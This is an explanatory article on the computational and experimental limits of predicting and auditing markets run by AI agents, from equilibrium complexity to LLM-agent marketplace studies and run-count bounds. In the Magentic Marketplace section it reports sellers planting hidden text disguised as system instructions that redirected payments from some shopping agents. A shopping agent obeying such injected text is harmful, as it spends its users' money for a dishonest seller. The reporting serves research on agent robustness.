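# Predicting, auditing and certifying the outcomes of markets run by AI agents

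## What it means to predict, audit or certify a market, and what makes that hard

An agent market is a market in which software agents choose offers, bids or trades for their owners. Some of these agents are older and narrow, such as high-frequency trading algorithms that react to share prices in fractions of a second. Newer ones run on large language models, take instructions in ordinary language, and can shop, bargain or place orders with little supervision. The agents' owners, the platforms that host them and regulators would all like to predict what will happen in these markets. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much work it takes to solve a problem, can help show whether such predictions are feasible. For some economic outcomes, nobody knows a method that reliably finds them in reasonable time, even given every fact about the market.

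Agents already do a lot of trading. In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times described retail investors who train agents to buy and sell shares, cryptocurrencies and prediction-market contracts (*AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*). Polymarket, OKX, Bybit and Kraken had added interfaces that make it easier for agents to place orders. Hadfield and Koh (*An Economy of AI Agents*, 2025) expect agents to work as shoppers and negotiators too, and note that algorithms already set prices on digital platforms.

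An agent's owner wants to know whether it will lose money to better agents, while platforms and regulators worry about the whole market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) cites the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers blame on interacting trading algorithms. Agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so people often won't be able to intervene while the market runs, and safeguards have to be in place beforehand.

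### Three tasks in one small market

Suppose two firms sell rival products through pricing agents. Every day each agent picks one of 30 pricing rules, such as matching the rival's last price or undercutting it by 2%. A public table gives both firms' profits for each of the 900 pairs of rules.

Predicting a market means saying, before it runs, what prices, allocations or behaviour it will produce. Here, the prediction is how often each agent will use each rule. An audit uses records or tests, while the market runs or afterwards, to judge whether conduct or an outcome met a stated standard. For example, an auditor might use a log of 1,000 days to judge whether the first firm's agent priced competently.

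A certificate is evidence that lets a third party check a claim about an outcome quickly, without redoing the work that produced it. The claim may concern a single outcome ("this pair of strategies is stable") or all of them ("no stable pair of strategies pays both firms more than a million a year"). One example is enough to show that a stable pair exists, but showing that no pair of some kind exists requires ruling out every candidate, which is usually much harder to do in a short document.

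It is generous to assume that the profit table is public. Hadfield and Koh observe that trained agents optimise something, but nobody can be sure what. Outsiders often have only black-box access, meaning they can run an agent on chosen inputs and see its outputs, but not its workings. The computational obstacles are a separate problem and would remain even if outsiders knew what the agents were optimising and how they worked.

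### Equilibrium and regret

Economists usually forecast by looking for an equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies from which no single agent gains by deviating alone. Strategies may be random: an agent might undercut on 70% of days and match on the rest. Write $A$ and $B$ for the two firms' profit tables, and $x$ and $y$ for the probabilities with which the agents use their rules. The pair $(x, y)$ is a Nash equilibrium if, for all alternative strategies $\hat{x}$ and $\hat{y}$,

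$$x^{T}Ay \ge \hat{x}^{T}Ay \quad \text{and} \quad x^{T}By \ge x^{T}B\hat{y}.$$

John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one.

In a market equilibrium, agents respond to prices rather than to one another. The equilibrium consists of prices $p$ and a bundle $x_i$ for each buyer $i$. Each buyer gets a bundle she likes best among those she can afford with her budget $m_i$, so $p \cdot x_i \le m_i$, and the bundles add up to what is for sale.

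An approximate equilibrium satisfies such conditions only up to a stated error. In the pricing game, an error of $\varepsilon$ means that neither firm could raise its expected profit by more than $\varepsilon$ by switching. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, warn that an approximate equilibrium may not lie close to any exact one. A forecaster who has found an approximate equilibrium therefore knows that neither firm can gain much by switching, but may still be wrong about the prices.

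Regret needs no equilibrium at all. It is how much more an agent would have earned by following a better fixed rule on the same history. If the first agent used rule $i_t$ on day $t$ and its rival used $j_t$, its regret after $T$ days is

$$R_T = \max_{k} \sum_{t=1}^{T} A(k, j_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} A(i_t, j_t).$$

For 30 rules and 1,000 days, this takes about 30,000 look-ups in the profit table, so an audit that checks only for low regret takes little computation. But the formula holds the rival's choices fixed, so the audit doesn't account for how a real rival might have responded to a different rule with different prices.

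### Finding an answer and checking one

Checking a proposed equilibrium of the pricing game means computing, for each firm, what each of the 30 rules would earn against the rival's strategy, and confirming that each agent uses only rules that earn the maximum. This takes 1,800 multiplications and some comparisons.

Finding the equilibrium is harder. If we knew which rules each agent uses with positive probability, we could find the probabilities by solving a system of linear equations and inequalities. But each agent has about a billion possible sets of rules, so there are roughly $10^{18}$ pairs of sets to try. Giving each agent one more rule multiplies that number by four, so faster computers help little.

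Complexity theorists count an algorithm as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that for some constants $c$ and $k$ it finishes within $cn^k$ steps on every input of length $n$. P is the class of problems that such algorithms can solve, and NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions they can check. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a fast way to turn any instance of X into an instance of Y, and to turn a solution of that instance back into a solution of X. A fast method for Y therefore gives a fast method for X. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP.

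It is NP-complete to find an equilibrium of the pricing game in which both agents earn at least $r$, or report that there is none. Gilboa and Zemel proved this in 1989, and *Computing Equilibria* (Roughgarden, 2009) gives a compact version of the proof. It converts the problem of choosing, from a larger group, a committee of $k$ people who all get along into a game between two players. Each player names a person and acts either "nice" or "mean". Two nice players earn 1 each if they name different people who get along, slightly more if they name the same person, and nothing if they name people who clash. A mean player who names the same person as a nice one takes $k$ from them. This threat stops nice players from naming a few people too often. To earn at least $r$ each, the players have to spread their choices evenly over $k$ people who all get along. Anyone who could quickly find such equilibria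 could therefore quickly choose the committee, and solve every other problem in NP.

A regulator who fears collusion would instead want a certificate that no equilibrium pays both firms $r$ or more. Nobody knows a general way to keep such certificates short, and none exists if NP ≠ coNP, a conjecture theorists believe as firmly as P ≠ NP.

### Why equilibrium search has a class of its own

If we ask for any equilibrium of the pricing game, not just one with high profits, the problem becomes a total search problem, meaning that every instance has a solution. NP-hardness is then no longer a suitable measure of its difficulty. If the committee problem did reduce to finding an equilibrium, a group with no harmonious committee would translate into a game, and by Nash's theorem that game would have an equilibrium. Anyone could check the equilibrium quickly and translate it back into the answer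 "no committee". Equilibria would therefore be short proofs that no harmonious committee exists, and NP would equal coNP, which is widely believed to be false.

Theorists therefore measure equilibrium search against a smaller class, PPAD (for "polynomial parity argument, directed"). Its defining problem involves a network of one-way links that is too large to write down. Every point has at most one link in and one link out, and two fast programs give the next and previous points. The network can contain only paths and loops. One point is known to start a path, so that path has to end somewhere, and the task is to find an end, or the start of some other path. Following the links from the known start always works, but the path may be exponentially long. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, a classic method for two-player games, searches for equilibria by following such a path.

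PPAD contains the problems that reduce to this search, and finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any of them. Daskalakis and colleagues proved this for three players by combining small games that act as arithmetic gates into a larger game. Its equilibria correspond to the fixed points of a given function, which are the points the function maps to themselves, and finding those was already known to be PPAD-complete. Chen and Deng soon extended the result to two players, so any problem in PPAD can be converted into finding an equilibrium in a profit table for two firms. Researchers have since shown similar hardness for competitive markets and first- and second-price auctions, according to *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026).

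Equilibria are easier to find in some games, such as those between two firms where one's gain is always the other's loss. Linear programming finds an equilibrium of these games in polynomial time. Games with three or more players can be harder because their exact equilibria may involve irrational numbers, so PPAD-completeness for these games applies to approximate equilibria.

These hardness results all depend on unproven assumptions, such as P ≠ NP and P ≠ PPAD. The second is the riskier assumption, because a fast method for all of NP would also find equilibria, but a fast way to find equilibria might not help with NP-complete problems. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open mathematical problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) took solace in the absence of P ≠ NP from the list. Later that month an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential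 Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP about how slow NP-complete problems must be. In early December Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still described P versus NP as unsolved.

In November OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, along with a formal version for the proof-checking software Lean. VP ≠ VNP does not settle P ≠ NP, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that Aaronson now feels, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP may not be far off. There is less news on PPAD, and *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (February 2026) still qualifies the hardness of Nash equilibrium with "unless P = PPAD".

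### From intractable to unpredictable

Daskalakis and colleagues say of equilibrium, "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market." An equilibrium predicts behaviour only if the agents reach it, and agents who reach it have collectively computed it. Roughgarden argues that if a program can imitate each trader's decisions in polynomial time, then a program can also efficiently imitate a moderate number of traders over a moderate number of rounds. If such a market reliably reached equilibrium, simulating it would be a fast algorithm for a problem that seems to have none. He calls part of this argument a leap of faith for human traders, but it takes much less faith for software agents, which are already programs.

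Other results measure how much information players must exchange rather than computing time, so they don't depend on any assumption about P and PPAD. Hart and Mansour showed that players who start out knowing only their own payoffs may need an amount of communication exponential in the number of players to reach a Nash equilibrium. In 2016, Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that no method of adapting to past play leads quickly to even an approximate equilibrium in every game, as Quanta Magazine's *In Game Theory, No Clear Path to Equilibrium* (2017) explains. In the same article, the computer scientist Noam Nisan concludes that anyone who thinks a particular game will reach equilibrium easily has to explain why.

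One standard reply from economists is that PPAD-hardness is a worst-case result. It rules out a fast method that works on every instance, but doesn't establish how hard typical instances are. Roughgarden concedes that the games in these proofs have an elaborate structure that seems unlikely in real life, and the Lemke–Howson algorithm appears to be efficient in practice. Even for NP-hard problems, some large instances have been solved. Eurasia Review recounts how Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003, and how researchers proved fourteen months later that no shorter one exists. The proof took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer, so a solvable instance can still require a great deal of computation. *On the Existence of Low-Rank Explanations for Mixed Strategy Behavior* (2013) defends Nash equilibrium on different grounds. Observed play may be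 consistent with some game whose equilibrium is easy to compute, even if equilibria in general are not. This helps to explain past behavior, but is less useful for predicting next month's prices from the actual profit table.

An approximate equilibrium may also be enough. With profits scaled to lie between 0 and 1, every two-player game with $n$ strategies each has an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium in which each player uses only about $(\ln n)/\varepsilon^2$ of them. Searching those small sets takes more than polynomial time but far less than exponential time. By 2009, polynomial-time methods could find equilibria with errors of around 1/3, which is a third of the full range of profits. If P ≠ PPAD, no polynomial-time method can achieve errors that shrink polynomially as the game grows. *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* (2026) shows that in some markets, finding prices is PPAD-hard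 even when a fixed error is allowed.

The remaining reply is that real agents may never reach equilibrium, which would make the difficulty of computing one irrelevant. *Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) models traders with limited computing power and finds that those with identical power may keep adjusting their strategies indefinitely. In his later lectures, *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), Roughgarden argues that intractability may not be the worst problem with Nash equilibrium. A game can have many equilibria, so a forecaster who finds one still doesn't know which will occur. He suggests more tractable targets such as correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal recommends an action to each player and no player gains by deviating from it.

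A more direct way to predict agents that never settle is to run copies of them and watch what they do. No hardness result for equilibria rules this out, and it takes about as much computing as the market itself. But it requires a copy of every agent and the data each will see. Tomašev and colleagues doubt that any single party will have all of this, because the agents in a market may belong to many people and organisations.

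## Experimental marketplaces of language-model agents

Since 2025 several groups have set up small experimental markets of language-model agents and recorded how they trade. Some of the behavior would have been hard to predict from prices and preferences alone. But the results depend heavily on which models take part, and many come from ten or fewer runs.

### A simulated market for restaurants and contractors

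*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source simulation, built at Microsoft, in which assistant agents shop for customers and service agents sell for businesses. All agents connect to a central server, where they can register, look up the available actions, and carry them out. The five actions are searching, sending a text message, sending a priced order proposal, paying, and checking for new messages. In a typical purchase, the assistant searches, messages some of the businesses it finds, receives proposals, and pays for one of them.

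The customers and businesses are synthetic. A small market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and a medium one has 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wants one to three items, such as a plate of flautas, and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. Assistants don't know at the start which businesses can meet the request or what they charge, so they have to ask.

A purchase succeeds only if it covers everything the customer asked for. Customer $i$'s utility from transaction $j$ is

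$$U_{ij} = V_i F_{ij} - P_j,$$

where $P_j$ is the price, $F_{ij}$ is 1 if the purchase succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, and $V_i$ is what success is worth to the customer. Bansal and colleagues set $V_i$ at twice the average price of the desired items. If flautas cost $11 on average, a customer who gets them for $10 at a restaurant with the right amenities gains $12. If the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating she wanted, she loses $10. Consumer welfare is the sum of these utilities over all completed purchases.

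As baselines, the researchers computed the results of three simple rules. One picks at random among businesses that sell the right items, another picks the cheapest of those, and the third picks at random among businesses with the right items and amenities. The best possible result comes from always choosing the cheapest business that meets every requirement. A program with all the data can find it almost instantly, because one customer's best purchase doesn't depend on anyone else's. Any shortfall therefore comes from the agents and how they search, not from computational difficulty.

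The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and smaller open models such as Alibaba's Qwen3. The researchers ran each experiment five times. When assistants received the three best-matching businesses directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible welfare. When assistants had to write their own queries and page through lists of ten results, the proprietary models did less well but still beat the two rules that ignore amenities. Qwen3-14b did badly either way, sometimes stopping before paying and sometimes buying far too much.

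Longer lists of search results lowered welfare. In the medium restaurant market, increasing the number of results from three to a hundred reduced it by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (running with minimal reasoning) and 65.4% for Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but didn't make better purchases as a result.

Assistants' preference for the first offer they received may be part of the explanation. Across all models, they accepted the first proposal 60–100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, though it was smaller in the mildest case, where GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors and accepted the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. A business in such a market gains more from answering quickly than from improving its food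 or cutting its prices. A forecaster would need data on response times to predict sales correctly, even if they knew every menu, price and preference.

Later work suggests that order effects have persisted. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of how sellers can influence AI shoppers, reports a strong bias towards options that come first. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, treats overcoming the first-proposal effect as a precondition for measuring a model's preferences. If an agent takes whatever comes first, its purchases reveal little about how it weighs price against quality.

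Models also differed in how easily sellers could fool them. Bansal and colleagues gave some businesses fake awards, invented reviews, or hidden text disguised as system instructions. Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. With GPT-4o and two of the smaller open models, the hidden instructions often redirected all payments to the dishonest business.

None of these agents learned from earlier rounds, and the businesses didn't adjust to what assistants were buying. In a real market, sellers who noticed the first-proposal effect would presumably compete to send the first proposal.

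### Real goods and unequal agents

For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had AI agents trade people's real belongings. In December 2025 it recruited 69 employees in its San Francisco office and gave each a budget of $100. Its model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting their owners again. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had. People later handed over the goods.

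Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and items. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants learned how the runs differed and which one counted only after completing a survey about all four. The run that counted was one of the two all-Opus runs.

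In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. Using all four runs, Anthropic estimates that an Opus agent sold the same item for $2.68 more than a Haiku agent would have, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are sizeable because the median price was $12. The same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once the analysis accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

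Participants hardly seemed to notice the difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. On a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference, because at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence. A seller who gets $38 for a broken bike has no reason to feel cheated unless she learns that another agent would have got $65.

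A platform that audited its agents by surveying customers would have found nothing wrong in Project Deal. Anthropic found the gap by running the same market again with different agents, which the operator of a live market usually can't do.

### Markets where theory makes a forecast

In some experiments, economic theory gives a definite forecast to compare with the agents' behavior. The simplest case is the double auction, the format of most stock exchanges, in which buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade happens when a bid meets an ask. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith showed that small groups of people trading this way soon approach the market equilibrium, even though each knows only their own limit price.

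In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated Smith's experiment with 11 buyer agents and 11 seller agents. The agents' limit prices ran from $0.75 to $3.25, which put the equilibrium at six trades per round at $2.00. They ran the market ten times with each of three models, for five rounds each time. No group of agents fully converged. In Smith's experiment, the typical distance of prices from equilibrium fell from 11.8% to 3.5% over five rounds. With GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest of the three models, it fell from 27.6% to 11.7%. With GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the distance rose and fell without settling.

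Markets of GPT-5.4 agents captured only 36–67% of the possible gains from trade. The agents kept improving their offers by one cent at a time, and buyers and sellers often had not agreed on a price when the round ended at its 300-turn limit. Struski and colleagues accept that a higher limit might have allowed more trades. The equilibrium of this market can be calculated by hand, so computational hardness does not explain why the forecast failed. The result also matters for collusion tests, which often treat prices above the competitive level as suspicious.

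In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) had three agents trade a security in a prediction market. The security pays £1 if the answer to a question is Yes and nothing if it is No. The answer depends on three yes/no signals, and each agent sees only some of them. An automated market maker quotes a price and moves it after every trade. An agent that cares only about the current round does best by moving the price to its own estimate of the probability of Yes. For all four of Galanis's designs, a theorem implies that in every Nash equilibrium the price eventually reflects all the traders' combined information.

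In the easiest design, the security pays if at least two signals are Yes. The first trader sees one Yes, calculates a 75% chance of at least one more, and moves the price to 0.75. The second trader sees another Yes, infers from the new price that the first trader saw one, and moves the price to 1.

In the hardest design, the security pays only if exactly two of the three signals are Yes. All three are Yes, so the security is worthless. The first trader sees signals two and three, the second sees one and three, and the third sees one and two. The first trader sees two Yeses, doesn't know the missing signal, and sets the price at 0.5. The second trader is in the same position and leaves the price unchanged.

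The third trader can work out the answer, but only by thinking about what the second would have done if signal three had been No. In that case, the second trader would have known that signal two was Yes, because otherwise the first would have seen two Nos and set the price at 0. Exactly two signals would have been Yes, so the second trader would have moved the price to 1. She didn't, so signal three must be Yes and the security is worth nothing.

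Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026 with eight models. The markets' median probability for the right answer was almost 1 in the two easier designs, 0.73 in the third and 0.5, equal to chance, in the hardest. In April he ran 576 more with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the share of markets whose final price came within 0.1 of the true value.

| Design | Four most capable teams, January | Newer models, April |
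|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the hardest design, the newer models' markets mostly failed by finishing near 0.5. The share that did so rose from 37.6% across all the January teams to 66% in April, while the share whose final price strongly favored the wrong answer fell from 30.3% to 10.4%. This change is safer for the traders but makes the price no more useful as a source of information.

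The median result can also hide the risk of a severe failure. Galanis scores each market by $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the final price of the correct answer. In January the median score was 0.089, which corresponds to a price of 0.91. The mean was 5.18, because a minority of markets had crashed, ending with the price of the correct answer near zero. The crash rate ranged from 1.4% in the easiest design to above 19% in the hardest.

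### Predictions written down in advance

Most of these findings describe what researchers noticed after the agents had traded. A stricter test is to publish exact predictions and pass marks before the first run, as Qian (2026) did for two experiments with Claude Opus 4.8 in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*.

In the first experiment, agents received partial information about a random event and bet against one another, with the winners splitting the pool. Qian predicted that for any two agents $a$ and $b$,

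$$G_a - G_b = I_a - I_b,$$

where $G$ is the expected growth rate of an agent's wealth and $I$ measures how much its stated probabilities differ from what it would say with no information. Both are in nats, a unit in which one fair coin flip carries about 0.69. The largest discrepancy was 0.046, just inside the pass mark of 0.05. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the equation holds automatically if the agents' probabilities are exactly right. The experiment mainly shows that Opus 4.8 interprets simple signals accurately.

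Qian also ran live betting markets for 40 rounds. As predicted, the agent with the most reliable signal ended up with at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs. Two agents with identical information were also predicted to finish about equally rich, but did so in only two of the four runs that Qian could score. He attributes this to the agents' habit of betting everything on one outcome, which meant that a single chance difference between the two agents' bets could leave a lasting gap in wealth.

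In the second experiment, the experimenter tried to steer a group of 20 agents to position 0 as they repeatedly chose among 16 positions. A reward rose to a peak of $12g$ at position 12, while a separate bonus of $\gamma$ drew agents to position 0. Agents also earned a little for standing together. The theory predicted that their average distance from position 0 would vary smoothly, in proportion to $Vg/\gamma$, where $V$ is how spread out the agents are.

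Qian couldn't test this formula, because it applies only when agents stay spread out, and in all 72 runs they bunched together. Where they gathered changed abruptly with the incentives. Whenever the bonus was larger than the peak reward, all 20 agents went to position 0. When it was smaller, they usually gathered near position 12. With $\gamma = 6$ and a peak reward of 8.4, seven of eight runs ended at or near the reward peak, and the eighth ended almost exactly at position 0.

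In a follow-up, raising $\gamma$ from 6 to 6.5 didn't help, while lowering $g$ from 0.7 to 0.2 sent everyone to position 0. Qian suggests that interventions in such groups either tip them into a different state or do nothing. But the two changes were very unequal, an 8% increase and a 71% cut, and the results come from one model in a very simple world. Still, a regulator who relied on the smooth formula and expected a slightly larger bonus to produce slightly better behaviour would have been wrong here.

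### How many runs are enough?

Suppose a platform wants to know how often its market crashes. It runs a simulation $n$ times and sees no crash. If the true crash rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is about 2.996. So 300 runs without a crash support a crash rate below about 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. If one crash occurs, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$.

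The approximation is too pessimistic for very small $n$, but even by the exact formula, five clean runs, the number behind each Magentic Marketplace result, can't rule out a rate of 45%. Ten clean runs, the number in the double auctions, can't rule out 26%. These experiments were designed to measure typical behaviour, and five runs may be enough for an effect as large as the first-proposal bias, but they provide very little evidence about rare disasters. Even 50 runs would include no crash about half the time if the crash rate were 1.4%.

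One of Qian's eight runs ended differently from the others. If that is the true rate, a researcher who does only five runs has a 51% chance of never seeing such an outcome, and would need 23 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Qian spent $138.76 on everything, including 104 runs of the steering experiment, or at most $1.33 per run. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about $4,000, so money is not the main obstacle at that scale. Bounding the rate at one in a million would take three million runs and about $4 million. A realistic market would also cost far more per run than 20 agents choosing positions.

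The more often a market will run, the lower the crash rate the platform needs. At a crash rate of 0.1%, a platform that hosts 10,000 such markets a day should expect ten crashes daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes a way to forecast rare failures with fewer tests. The method estimates how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, tracks how the highest of these probabilities grow as the test set gets larger, and extends the trend to the scale of a real deployment. It can extrapolate to billions of queries, far too many to test individually, but the forecaster has to assume that the trend continues and that future queries resemble the test queries.

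The formula also requires the runs to be independent. A hundred shoppers in one simulated market count as one run, because they deal with the same sellers and a single failure can affect them all. Runs that reuse the same starting conditions are not fully independent either. Qian used eight random seeds, which are numbers that fix the random parts of a set-up, and tried each under nine combinations of incentives. In each of three combinations, one run ended near position 0 while the others stayed far away. His published data show that all three of these runs used the same seed, so the 72 runs provide much less evidence about rare outcomes than 72 independent runs would.

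Even a very large number of independent runs can bound only an outcome's average rate over the conditions that the simulation samples. A dishonest seller chooses conditions deliberately. If one sentence in a product description redirects every payment, millions of runs with honest descriptions won't reveal it. Testers can search for such sentences, but some questions have proven lower bounds on the number of black-box queries needed to answer them.

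### When the bound stops applying

The calculation assumes that the real market has the same crash rate $p$ as the simulated one. If someone changes the agents, the rate may be different, and the old runs no longer bound it. The platform then has to start counting runs again, unless it has a separate reason to think the change doesn't matter.

A model update that an agent's owner might see as routine can substantially change which products the agent buys. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had shopping agents choose among eight products on a mock web page. Sales shifted substantially between products when Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which favoured the bottom row of the page, with the official release, which favoured the top row.

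The effects of a new prompt are hard to predict. Allouah and colleagues found that telling agents to be price-sensitive made them more so, but telling them to ignore a product's position barely helped. Instructions about format can matter too. In Qian's first attempt at the betting markets, agents often ran out of space before stating their bets, and his program could read only 36% of the bets. It replaced the rest with even bets across all outcomes. These replacements drove the changes in wealth he first observed. He then asked the agents to state their bets first, gave them more space, and reran the markets.

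An agent's results can change when the other agents change, even if its own model and prompt stay the same. In Project Deal, Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. In Galanis's prediction markets, agents with higher scores on an index of general capability earned more, but agents earned less when the average score in their market was higher. Sellers may also adapt to AI buyers. Allouah and colleagues had an AI agent rewrite product descriptions to appeal to AI shoppers, and a single rewrite significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of their experiments. If agents learn from one another while they trade, their behaviour can become chaotic, with tiny initial differences growing into large ones.

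Simulations of simpler trading programs have similar trouble with exact numbers. *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage* (2026) describes an attempt to rebuild a well-known model of high-speed trading from its published description. The best version reproduced most qualitative patterns, such as which settings gave higher or lower values, but its numbers failed to match the original in every setting where information reached traders with a delay.

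A platform can keep its bound valid for longer by fixing the model version and prompt of every agent it runs, and by repeating the simulation before each update. This works for a company that runs all the agents itself, as Anthropic did in Project Deal. In an open market, owners can switch models or rewrite instructions at any time, and the platform may not find out until the agents start to behave differently.

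## Market-clearing prices: when even an approximate answer is hard to find

A forecaster who can't keep track of every agent's model and prompt could ignore how the agents trade and ask which prices would balance supply and demand. This requires knowing only what is for sale, how much money each buyer has, and what each buyer wants. The simplest version of this problem is the Fisher market, which the economist Irving Fisher described in 1891. Buyers with fixed budgets face a fixed supply of goods. They can buy any fraction of a good, and they have no use for leftover money.

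Computers can find market-clearing prices quickly if the buyers' preferences are simple enough. But a limit on how much of a good each buyer can use makes the general problem PPAD-hard, even if the forecaster accepts prices that leave some stock unsold.

### Two kinds of error

Choose units so that there is exactly one unit of each good. Buyer $i$ has a budget $m_i$ and gets utility $u_i(x_i)$ from a bundle $x_i$, which contains an amount $x_{ij}$ of each good $j$. At prices $p$, let $U_i^*(p)$ be the highest utility she could afford. The prices and bundles form an $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-approximate market equilibrium if, for every buyer $i$ and every good $j$,

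$$p \cdot x_i \le m_i, \qquad u_i(x_i) \ge (1-\delta)\,U_i^*(p), \qquad \Big|\sum_i x_{ij} - 1\Big| \le \varepsilon.$$

The clearing error $\varepsilon$ limits how much of any good can be left over or oversold. The bundle error $\delta$ limits how far any buyer's utility can fall below the most she could get within her budget, as a fraction of that maximum. Both errors are zero in an exact equilibrium.

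Suppose a cloud provider sells one block of processor time and one block of storage to agents that buy for Ann and Ben.

| | Budget | Value of all the processor time | Value of all the storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | $120 | 90 points | 60 points |
| Ben | $30 | 30 points | 60 points |

Utilities are linear, so half a block is worth half as many points. Someone proposes prices of $90 for the processor time and $60 for the storage. We can check them by dividing each buyer's points for a good by its price. Ann gets 1 point per dollar from either good, so any bundle that uses up her budget is a best one for her. Ben gets a third of a point per dollar from processor time and 1 point from storage, so he wants only storage. If Ann buys all the processor time and half the storage, and Ben buys the other half, both have a best bundle and nothing is left over, so the prices are an equilibrium.

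Now suppose Ann can use only half of the processor time, so that her utility from an amount $x$ is $\min\{90x, 45\}$. At the old prices, at least half of the processor time would go unsold. Only Ben can use the other half, and he will buy it only if processor time costs at most half as much as storage. If it cost less than that, he would spend all his money on it and want more than half a block. Processor time must therefore cost exactly half as much as storage. Since the buyers spend $150 in total, the prices must be $50 for processor time and $100 for storage. Ann buys half of the processor time for $25 and 95% of the storage for $95, and Ben buys the rest. One buyer's limit has cut the price of processor time by 44% and raised the price of storage by 67%.

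Prices of $60 and $90 would be slightly wrong, and the error can appear in either $\varepsilon$ or $\delta$. Ann would buy half of the processor time and all of the storage. If Ben took the remaining processor time, the market would clear exactly, but he would get 15 points when his $30 could have bought storage worth 20 points to him. That gives $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 1/4$. If Ben insisted on storage, both buyers would have their best bundles, but half of the processor time would go unsold and the provider would be a third of a block short of storage. That gives $\varepsilon = 1/2$ and $\delta = 0$.

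### Where the problem becomes hard

Ann's limited utility is separable piecewise-linear concave (SPLC). A buyer's total utility is the sum of a separate utility for each good, and each of these is made of straight pieces that get flatter as the amount of the good grows. Checking proposed prices and bundles is still easy. For each buyer, the checker divides the slope of every piece by the good's price, sorts the resulting ratios, and spends the budget on the pieces with the highest ratios first. With 1,000 buyers, 100 goods and three pieces per utility, the checker calculates and sorts 300,000 ratios.

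Finding the prices is harder because nobody knows in advance which pieces each buyer will fill. We could reason through the cases with two buyers and one limit, but the number of cases grows exponentially with the size of the market.

For linear utilities, several algorithms avoid this search and find an exact equilibrium in polynomial time. Fast methods also exist for SPLC markets with a fixed number of goods or buyers, and for markets of "gross substitutes", where raising the price of one good never lowers demand for another. Linear utilities meet this condition because buyers respond to a higher price by switching to other goods. Ann, however, may buy less storage when the price of processor time rises. If it goes from $50 to $60 a block, she still wants half a block, which now costs her $30 instead of $25, so she has less to spend on storage.

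By 2011, researchers had proved that finding an equilibrium for SPLC utilities is PPAD-complete, even when the allowed clearing error shrinks only polynomially as the market grows. They had not settled whether allowing a fixed error, such as 5% of each good, would make the problem easy. *Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* proves that the problem remains PPAD-complete for every constant error $\varepsilon$ below 1/11. So if P ≠ PPAD, no polynomial-time method can bring supply and demand within 9% of each other for every good in every such market. The same bound holds for exchange markets, where buyers bring goods instead of money. Earlier work on exchange markets had shown hardness only for an extremely small error that nobody had calculated.

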